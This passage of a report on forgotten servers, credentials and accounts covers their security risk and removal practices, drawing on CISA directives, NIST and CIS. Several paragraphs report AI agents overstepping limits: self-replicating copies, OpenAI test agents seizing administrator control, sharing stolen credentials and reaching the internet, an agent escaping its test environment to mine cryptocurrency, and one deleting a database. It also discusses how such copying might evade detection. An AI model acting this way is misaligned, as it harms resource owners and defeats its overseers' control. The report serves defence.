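A copy of a capable model needs GPUs, which most old office servers lack. According to ThePrint, AI servers accounted for only about 2% of servers' energy use when American researchers published a data-centre estimate in 2016, and servers with GPUs began to spread the following year. Koomey and Taylor's data came from 2014 and 2015, so very few of the comatose servers they counted could have run such a model.

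Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, thinks it is infeasible for now for a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos to replicate because it needs too many resources. Air and colleagues largely agree about the present, saying that few internet-facing servers have suitable GPUs and that the most capable models may need specialised equipment. But they expect this obstacle to shrink as smaller models improve and companies install more GPUs. The smaller models that copied themselves in their tests needed only one data-centre GPU. Today's AI servers will also age, and some will presumably end up without an owner.

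An old server's lack of GPUs matters much less if the agent keeps running where it is. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) stresses that the weights of the July agents never left OpenAI's hardware, so somebody could still have cut the power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* calls the same incident a clear case of unauthorised resource acquisition. Both descriptions fit, since the agents took over outside accounts without moving their weights there. They used the accounts to relay traffic and store data, which an old server without a GPU could also do. METR's scenario of copies that nobody can switch off requires much more than such a server.

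Cloud accounts may be more useful than old machines to an agent that needs computing power. A credential for a cloud AI service gives access to a model running on the provider's hardware, and Datadog reports that criminals steal such credentials and resell the access. By September 2026, more than one in five organisations in its data used a cloud AI service. A leftover key from an abandoned AI trial could therefore be more useful to an intruder than a rack of comatose servers. But the provider can cancel the key, so it would still have some control over an agent that relied on it.

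Live Science also mentions a December 2025 study in which researchers linked to Alibaba said that an experimental agent had broken out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. This suggests that an agent may take computing power without being told to, though the article doesn't connect the case to forgotten equipment.

### Whether the owner would notice

A server that suddenly becomes busy after six months of inactivity should be easy to spot. Air and colleagues list several signs that would reveal a self-copying agent, including large file transfers and unusual GPU use.

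Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compares many such test environments to "soft jelly". He expects the results to look much less frightening on a company network with "even a medium level of monitoring".

Air and colleagues reply that companies that work with AI routinely move large models, and that the agents they studied copied files and set up software in varying ways, so defenders have no fixed pattern to look for. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while the median time they cite for companies to detect an intrusion is 10 days. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the median covers many kinds of intrusion, most of which involve nothing as conspicuous as copying a large model.

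Forgotten assets may not meet O'Reilly's condition. A sudden burst of activity helps defenders notice an intruder only if something records it and somebody checks the record, and neither may happen for a machine missing from the company's inventory. The premise therefore holds best for assets that are unmonitored as well as idle. An intruder who only relays a little traffic would also be much harder to notice than one who installs a model.

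Staff can also see the warning signs and misjudge them. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research network. Responders traced it to the hacking test and found that agents were using a software store to pass messages, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents' activity took the store down on 4 July, and staff then found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents reached the public internet the next day. This was a busy system at a company that expected its agents to attempt hacking, so an alert from a machine without an owner might well get a worse response.

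### Whether agents add to what human attackers do

Human attackers were using old passwords, leftover accounts and unsupported routers before agents could. Datadog concludes that AI is changing the "speed and scale" of cloud security but "not its fundamentals". Ed Williams of the security company LevelBlue argues much the same in TechRadar's *Why AI is accelerating old cyber risks, not creating new ones*. He worries that boards will buy AI-specific products while their asset inventories remain incomplete and their accounts keep excessive privileges. In *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, Cosgrove (2026) emphasises the access that agents inherit.

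In its technical report on the July incident, OpenAI describes it as the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. OpenAI argues that organisations should stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction or that the limits of human attention and coordination will constrain it. There is good evidence that the agents coordinated. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), thousands of agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages. In one case, an agent found 14 exposed credentials belonging to Hugging Face users, checked that they worked and posted them for the others. Criminals also trade stolen passwords, but here one agent's discovery became available to all the others without any person arranging it.

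The two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest. OpenAI concedes that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions" and that least privilege, separation of systems and strong authentication remain "as vital as ever". Datadog calls long-lived credentials "even more dangerous in an agentic age". Both would want a company to remove forgotten keys. Both sides also have commercial reasons for their emphasis. Datadog and LevelBlue sell conventional security services. OpenAI sells AI, recommends more of it for defence, and looks better if its own failure was an early sign of an industry-wide change.

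Whether better security practice would be enough remains in dispute. Lorica (2026), in *The model may not be your biggest risk*, argues that calling the July agents "rogue" explains little, because people had switched off the safety filters and built isolation weaker than the test assumed. OpenAI's own report that many research jobs shared a single credential for the software store supports this view. But the agents also exploited previously unknown flaws, which routine patching would not have closed.

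How a model is set up, as well as what permissions it has, can greatly affect how likely it is to misuse an opening. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and surrounding software used in OpenAI's products. Researchers from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. Axios reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent a repeat as agents become more capable.

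The clearest danger that AI agents add is that forgotten resources can now be misused without anyone intending it. Colonial Pipeline's old profile was dangerous because criminals wanted money. The agent that used someone's token while looking for a protein file was not targeting the token's owner, and the people training it had not asked it to take anything. Watkins and the other experts in Live Science still consider criminals who use agents the more immediate worry, which fits the attacks that Sysdig and Unit 42 have described. But having nothing worth stealing gives an owner less protection against an agent that only needs somewhere to store a file.

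## Practices that find and remove forgotten assets and access

Owners protect forgotten servers and keys from criminals and AI agents in the same way, by finding them and then either maintaining or removing them. The work is never finished because staff keep adding new servers and keys.

Much of the detailed guidance comes from three American bodies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of security measures usually called SP 800-53. The Center for Internet Security (CIS) publishes a shorter list, the CIS Controls. CISA issues binding operational directives, which civilian federal agencies must follow. CIS and CISA usually set deadlines in days, but NIST often leaves the deadline blank for each organisation to fill in. One agency can therefore close a departing employee's account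 the same day and another can take a month, and both can still be following SP 800-53.

### Finding everything and comparing the lists

Since 3 April 2023, CISA's directive 23-01 has required civilian agencies to run an automated search for machines on their networks every seven days. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the search must cover at least all the agency's IPv4 addresses, the older and still common kind of internet address. Every 14 days, agencies must also start checking the machines they have found for known flaws. Checking a large network can take longer than 14 days, so CISA's guidance on the directive (2022) tells agencies to start the next check on time even if the last is still running.

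The guidance distinguishes asset management, which monitors and administers enrolled machines, from asset discovery, which looks for anything on the network. CISA notes that a machine can drop out of a management tool through inactivity, and staff then have to discover it again. A company that uses its management tool as its inventory may therefore lose track of its comatose servers first.

Discovery software can try to contact every address, or it can watch passing traffic for machines it doesn't recognise. CISA considers contacting every address feasible only on smaller networks, but watching traffic could miss a server that sends nothing. The directive leaves out online applications run by another company, because agencies often can't scan them. If an employee builds an AI agent inside such an application, the weekly search won't find it.

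One search is therefore not enough. At the imaginary retailer, a network search would probably find the old reporting server, the cloud bill would show the test server, and the identity system would list the service account. To find all three, staff would have to compare the lists and ask about anything that appears on one but not another. SP 800-53 supports this with measures for updating the inventory whenever staff install or remove something, and for automatically detecting unauthorised components.

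A newer directive, 26-04, requires agencies to list and tag the assets that outsiders can reach, SecurityWeek reports. Most server counts leave out this information. Public exposure is also one of the four criteria that determine how quickly an agency must fix a flaw, according to ExecutiveGov. Once an agency finds a forgotten server on the open internet, fixing its flaws should therefore take higher priority.

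The best evidence that finding unused machines leads to their removal comes from four facilities that Koomey and Taylor measured twice, where the share of comatose servers fell from 34% to 8% in a year. Some of those facilities added servers in the meantime, which lowers the share even if nobody removes anything, but the total would have had to more than quadruple to explain the whole drop. The study had no control group. As a rough comparison, 23% of servers were comatose in 2015 at seven other facilities that joined the sample that year.

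The managers of the four facilities already had software for finding waste, and they could save money by acting on what it found. A company less concerned about its electricity bill might do less with the same findings. The study also didn't check what happened to the accounts, domain names and disks of the servers that disappeared from the count, or whether the facilities had fewer security breaches.

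### Giving every asset an owner

A list of machines is of little use if nobody can decide what to do with them. CIS's *5.1* requires account inventories to record at least each person's name, username, department, and start and stop dates. The organisation must check at least quarterly that every active account is authorised. The Art of Service's *CIS Controls v8 CIS-5.5* describes a similar register for service accounts that records the owning department, purpose and review date. Staff also check this register at least quarterly.

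Recording a department as the owner avoids one failure in the retailer's story, because the department is still there after the engineer leaves. But a department can own an account without anyone in it feeling responsible. Facebook's experience also suggests that filling in the owner field is easier than keeping it correct, since reorganisations keep changing who the owner should be.

Quarterly reviews also take time. A company with 1,000 service accounts would make 4,000 decisions a year. At five minutes each, that is about 333 hours, or nearly nine working weeks for one person. A reviewer with that many decisions to make may approve everything. Asking the owner what would stop working if the account closed can make the answers more useful, because the company will need that information when it wants to revoke a key.

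The organisation also has to decide what happens if no owner comes forward. Under the SP 800-53 measure in CSF Tools' *AC-2(3): Disable Accounts*, the default is to disable accounts that no longer belong to a user, have expired, break the organisation's policy or have been inactive for too long. If the organisation disables accounts that nobody claims, people who still need them have a reason to respond.

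### Retiring an asset completely

After the retailer switches off its reporting server, it still has to deal with the server's web name, service account, keys, data and disks. If the web name points to a rented cloud resource, staff should delete the name first, because giving up the resource before the name leaves a dangling record, even if only for a few hours. The company may need to keep an empty storage bucket so that a stranger can't claim its name, unless it used one of Amazon's newer reserved names.

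CIS requires a documented process that sets data retention limits and disposal requirements, with a review at least once a year. The retention limit matters most for copies, such as a test database that an engineer filled with real customer records, because nobody will ask to delete a copy that everyone has forgotten.

NIST's SP 800-88 is the main American guide to sanitizing disks and other storage. It defines sanitization as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort", so a method that stops a casual buyer from recovering data may not stop a laboratory. The second revision, published in September 2025 (NIST, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, 2025), was the first update since 2014 (Connolly, *NIST 800-88 Rev.2*).

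The revision gives less instruction on wiping particular devices and more on setting up an organisation-wide programme. For most techniques, it now refers readers to IEEE 2883, an engineering standard, to US National Security Agency specifications, or to a standard the organisation has approved. The exception is cryptographic erase, in which staff destroy the key to encrypted data and leave the data in place. This is quick, but it works only if the data was encrypted throughout and no copy of the key survives.

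ESET's second-hand routers show why a programme is needed. Some of the former owners had hired outside firms to wipe or destroy them, so good wiping instructions would not have helped these owners, who needed someone to check the result. SP 800-53 includes measures for tracking, documenting and verifying sanitization, and for wiping devices remotely. Remote wiping could help with laptops that former staff never return, but only if the laptops reconnect to a network.

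### Deadlines for devices without security fixes

CISA's Directive 26-02, issued on 5 February 2026, deals with end-of-support devices at the edge of a network. Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* lists routers, firewalls, switches and wireless access points among the equipment the directive covers. The dates below are calculated from the periods given in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Shifts Federal Cyber Security Landscape with Sweeping Mandate*.

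| Deadline | What civilian agencies must do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Update unsupported software to a supported version, if one exists and the update would not disrupt critical work |
| 5 May 2026 | Send CISA an inventory of their devices that appear on its list |
| 5 February 2027 | Remove listed devices whose support ends by that date, and extend the inventory to all edge devices that are unsupported or will be within 12 months |
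| 5 August 2027 | Remove all the unsupported edge devices they have identified |
| 5 February 2028 | Have a continuous process that finds such devices and removes them before support ends |

The February 2027 step covers listed devices with an end-of-support date "on or before this twelve-month deadline", according to the directive's wording quoted in Decipher's *US Gov Directive Cracks Down on Unsupported Edge Devices* (2026). If a maker ends support for a listed firewall in January 2027, the agency has only weeks to remove it, even though the firewall was fully supported when CISA issued the order. Help Net Security's summary differs, describing the step as covering devices that have already passed their end-of-support dates.

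CISA tracks agencies' progress with the Office of Management and Budget, part of the White House, and doesn't fine agencies that miss a deadline. Most of the removal deadlines are still ahead, so it is too early to judge the results.

Directive 26-02 also leaves out operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes such as pumping water. Directive 23-01 covers this equipment if it has a network address, so agencies have to find an old pump controller on their network, but 26-02 doesn't require them to replace it. *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT* (Starks, 2026) reports that a coalition is urging CISA to issue a separate directive for operational technology. Hackers targeted such equipment in attacks on the water sector in the summer of 2026, and government auditors say agencies have not taken the security steps already required of them.

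The directive doesn't apply to private companies or households, which own most of the routers in botnets like SocksEscort. *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a fact sheet from CISA, the FBI and the NCSC, encourages all organisations to follow the same approach, look for undocumented devices and record when each device's support ends. According to Decipher, CISA has not released its list publicly, so companies can't copy it. CISA has also promoted OpenEoX, a common format for publishing support dates, which ExecutiveGov says could help organisations identify unsupported technology. If manufacturers adopt it, a company's inventory software could flag a router before its last security fix.

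### Removing access when people leave

Open Security Architecture's *PS-04 Personnel Termination* sets out the SP 800-53 rule for departures. When someone's employment ends, the organisation must disable their access within a period it has set, revoke their credentials and retrieve property such as keys and identity cards. It must also keep its own access to the information the person controlled. A related measure in Open Security Architecture requires organisations to manage accounts in step with transfers as well as departures. Customs and Border Protection and FEMA both struggled to do this.

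The rule ties these steps to the end of employment, which is too late for people on paid leave, like the Internal Revenue Service staff who took deferred resignation. An organisation could avoid this delay by starting the steps on the person's last working day. Contractors need a separate trigger if they don't appear in the personnel system. Customs and Border Protection's fixes include a new way of removing contractors.

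Inactivity limits catch some of the accounts that this process misses. CIS tells organisations to delete or disable accounts after 45 days of inactivity, where their systems support it. Federal agencies often use 90 days. But any login resets the count, so an attacker who regularly used a departed administrator's account would keep it from looking dormant.

An audit of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission shows how exceptions can defeat a rule that otherwise works. *Status of Recommendations* (Virkar, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that its automated tools correctly disabled accounts after 90 days of inactivity, except for some that belonged to people who had recently left. Staff had manually re-enabled those accounts to preserve their contents, and the tools didn't allow for that. NIST's departure rule does require the agency to keep access to the information of people who leave, but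 moving the files to another account would preserve them without reopening the old one.

Single sign-on lets staff reach their other accounts through one central account, so when someone leaves, the company can shut off all the access it provides in one place. Datadog found that 63% of organisations in its AWS data used only single sign-on for the AWS management console in 2026, up from 55% in 2024. Another 18% mixed it with separate AWS accounts, and 19% used only separate accounts.

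Datadog used login records to identify companies that use only single sign-on. A company that moved its staff to single sign-on but left their old AWS passwords working would count as one of these as long as nobody logged in with those passwords. The eight-point rise is therefore good evidence that login habits changed, but weak evidence that companies removed leftover accounts. Datadog says the rise roughly matches the rate at which organisations remove long-lived credentials, but its two percentages always add up to 100, so a rise in one has to match a fall in the other.

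### Letting credentials expire

Unlike every practice described so far, expiry works even if nobody remembers the credential. Suppose a company creates 1,000 keys a year and never revokes any. After five years it has 5,000 working keys, 2,000 of them more than three years old. If each key instead expires after 90 days, the number of working keys levels off at about 1,000 × 90/365, or 247.

This calculation assumes that each key serves a task that ends within 90 days. A program that runs all year needs about four such keys a year. If the company has 1,000 such programs, it will issue about 4,000 keys a year and have roughly 1,000 working at once. The number of working keys then depends on how many programs are running now, and programs that stopped years ago no longer add to it.

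Automatic renewal can undo part of the benefit of expiring keys. If the retailer's reporting program fetches a new key every 90 days, it keeps its access for as long as it runs, even though nobody reads the reports. Expiry removes the keys of programs that have stopped, but someone still has to find the programs that are running and no longer needed.

Credentials can last for much less than 90 days. A software release pipeline, which automatically tests and installs new code, can prove its identity at each run and receive a credential that soon expires. Among Datadog's customers that use GitHub Actions with AWS, the share relying entirely on this method rose from 37% in 2024 to 45% in 2025 and 54% in 2026. In 2026, the share was 22% on Google Cloud and 5% on Azure, where another 52% of users combined the method with long-lived credentials.

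These figures also come from activity records, so a company that changed its pipelines but forgot to revoke the old keys would count as a success. Datadog's two trends don't come from controlled trials and, like the server study, don't show whether anyone avoided a breach.

Datadog recommends organisation-wide settings that block the creation of new long-lived keys. At the company in the example, such a ban would stop the total from growing but leave the 5,000 existing keys in place. Datadog also describes malware that steals short-lived credentials from cloud machines, though the thief has only a limited time to use them. By contrast, 64% of the working credentials that GitGuardian found in public code in 2022 still worked in January 2026.

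### When nobody knows what a key will break

The main obstacle to these practices is fear of causing an outage. GitGuardian's article in The Hacker News says that knowledge of what depends on a key is scattered across a company. One team knows where the key appears in the code, another knows which account it belongs to, and a third runs the vault, the protected store for the company's keys. The developers who could combine this knowledge are busy with other work. An outage would also be immediate and easy to blame on someone, whereas a break-in might never happen.

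GitGuardian recommends revoking the old key last. Staff issue a replacement, put it in the vault and change every program to fetch it from there. They then watch for problems, revoke the original and confirm that it no longer works. This is sensible for a key in daily use, but "never first" is too strict for every case. If an intruder is already using a powerful key, an hour's outage may do less harm than another day of access. A stale key doesn't need a replacement, because nothing uses it.

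Usage records can help distinguish a stale key from a needed one if they go back far enough to include yearly jobs. The CIS limit of 45 days of inactivity would disable a account that staff use once a quarter between uses. Someone would then have to re-enable it each quarter or grant an exception, and exceptions need an end date, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's accounts show.

Staged disabling helps when staff are still unsure whether a key is in use. They disable the key before deleting it, so they can restore it within minutes if something fails. Logged failures to use the key may also show which program still needs it. Microsoft's Scream Test did much the same with servers.

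If staff disable a key for only 30 days before deleting it, they have about a one-in-three chance of noticing a job that needs it once a quarter, and about a one-in-twelve chance for a yearly job. An intruder can't use a disabled key, so staff can leave it disabled for more than a year before deleting it. A server, however, uses power and can still be attacked while it is on, so staff should switch it off or disconnect it for the trial period.

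A named owner can shorten the wait by explaining what the key was for. When keys have no owner, staff can start with those whose misuse would do the most damage. GitGuardian warns against ranking leaked keys only by whether an automatic check shows that they work, and says this misses 46% of the critical ones. That figure depends on GitGuardian's own definition of critical, but the advice is sound because many kinds of key have no automatic check.

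### Cutting unused permissions

An inactivity limit closes unused accounts but leaves unused permissions on active ones, such as the account of an employee who opens an application every day and uses 17% of the available permissions, as in Cyera's data. To remove the unused permissions, the company has to compare what each account is allowed to do with what it has done. Rare tasks are a problem here too, so a company might let people request an unusual permission for a day and then withdraw it automatically. An accountant could get the right to reopen last year's books this way instead of holding it all year.

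A company can also restrict where a permission works. These restrictions, which Datadog calls data perimeters, require a request to come from a trusted account or network, so a key that leaks onto the internet may be useless to whoever finds it. The share of AWS organisations with at least one data perimeter rose from 40% in 2025 to 55% in 2026.

Most of these restrictions protect individual storage buckets. Two kinds of rule apply across many accounts, but only 2.3% of the organisations used one and 0.4% used the other. A company could have protected its best-known bucket and left an old one open, and Datadog would still count it among the 55%. Meanwhile, the share of organisations running machines in their central management account, where one hijacked machine could expose everything, rose from 9% to 14%.

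### Watching for sudden use

Some dormant accounts have to stay open, such as an emergency login for when normal logins fail. Staff can set an alert for any use of these accounts. If a company had 2,000 dormant accounts and 5% of them were used legitimately once a year, the alert would produce 100 false alarms a year, or about two a week, which one person could investigate. The same alert wouldn't be useful on accounts in daily use, because routine logins would constantly trigger it.

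The alert works only if the system sends its records to someone who reads them. The Internal Revenue Service's equipment-tracking system did not do this. The person who receives the alert also needs the inventory and the owner's name to know what normal use looks like and whom to call.

### Access rules for AI agents

The same steps apply to the agents a company runs itself, but agents often fall outside its normal reviews. In *A five-part inventory for your AI agent credentials* (Help Net Security, 2026), Roy Katmor, who runs the identity security company Orchid, describes an agent that helps new employees get started. It connects to personnel, payroll, ticketing and other systems, and each connection has its own token, key, service account or borrowed human account. The company has approved the agent and the tool that staff used to build it, but not necessarily all of these credentials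 and accounts.

Katmor recommends recording five things for each agent: its owner and purpose, the tools it can reach, the credentials it uses, what those credentials actually allow, and what it does when it runs. Staff can then check whether the agent's access and behavior match the purpose they approved. He also wants a way to switch off one agent without stopping the rest. His company has an interest in selling such controls, and he presents no measurements to support his argument, but the list covers most of the ways an agent's access goes wrong.

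Letting an agent use a person's account is probably the worst of the options. The agent gets all the permissions that person has accumulated, and the logs may not show which of the two took an action. If the person leaves, closing the account stops the agent without warning, which gives staff a reason to keep the account open. Giving the agent a separate identity avoids these problems, though that identity can still have far too much access if someone copies a broad role onto it.

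The agent's credentials should also be short-lived. For access to AI models in the cloud, Datadog advises companies to use the temporary identity of the program making the request, where the service supports it, instead of a separate permanent key. An agent that runs for ten minutes could receive a credential that opens only the files its task needs and expires after an hour, so no working credential remains after that.

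Giving each agent's account an end date would deal with the agents that people build, try once and forget. SP 800-53 already includes a measure for automatically disabling or removing temporary accounts after a set period, and a company could treat every agent's account as temporary unless its owner renews it. Applying the dormancy limits for people's accounts to agents would also make a large difference. In Arrakis' study, 76% of agents had not run for 60 days, so at least that share would have exceeded CIS's 45-day limit. Some of those would be agents that run only once a quarter, so staff should disable idle agents before deleting them.

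Two industry groups, the Cybersecurity Coalition and the Better Identity Coalition, have submitted comments to NIST on rules for agents, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. Some measures in NIST's existing catalogue, SP 800-53, already apply to agents, including those for identifying software services and for keeping unencrypted, unchanging credentials out of programs. A company therefore doesn't need to wait for a new standard before giving an agent its own account.

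### Whether AI can help keep the lists

AI tools could plausibly help with the dull parts of this work, such as recognising that two differently named entries are the same server, or reading old tickets to suggest an owner. The evidence so far is indirect and comes mostly from studies of attacks. In Carlini and colleagues' experiment with Enron's emails, a language model found about twice as many passwords as a standard tool. A company could run the same search on its own messages to find credentials it needs to replace, at a cost of up to $100 for half a million emails.

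In the ransomware attack that Unit 42 investigated, agents wrote an 80-page report on the victim's security faults. This suggests that agents can survey an unfamiliar network quickly, but nobody has published a check of how many faults the report missed or got wrong. Missed faults matter more to someone building an inventory, which needs to be complete, than to an attacker, who needs only one fault that works.

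Much of this work doesn't require AI. Ordinary software can search a network every seven days or disable an unused account after 45 days. Researchers could test whether AI adds anything by placing a known set of unused machines and accounts in a company's systems, then comparing how many AI and ordinary software each find, how often each names the right owner, and how often each marks something useful for removal. The last measure is especially important because an agent can do damage while trying to fix a problem, as one did when it deleted PocketOS' database.

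An inventory tool also needs visibility into nearly everything, which makes its account attractive to an intruder. The tool's owner can let it read settings and activity records without giving it permission to read customers' files or delete anything. The tool can then list proposed removals, and the people responsible for each asset can decide whether to approve them.
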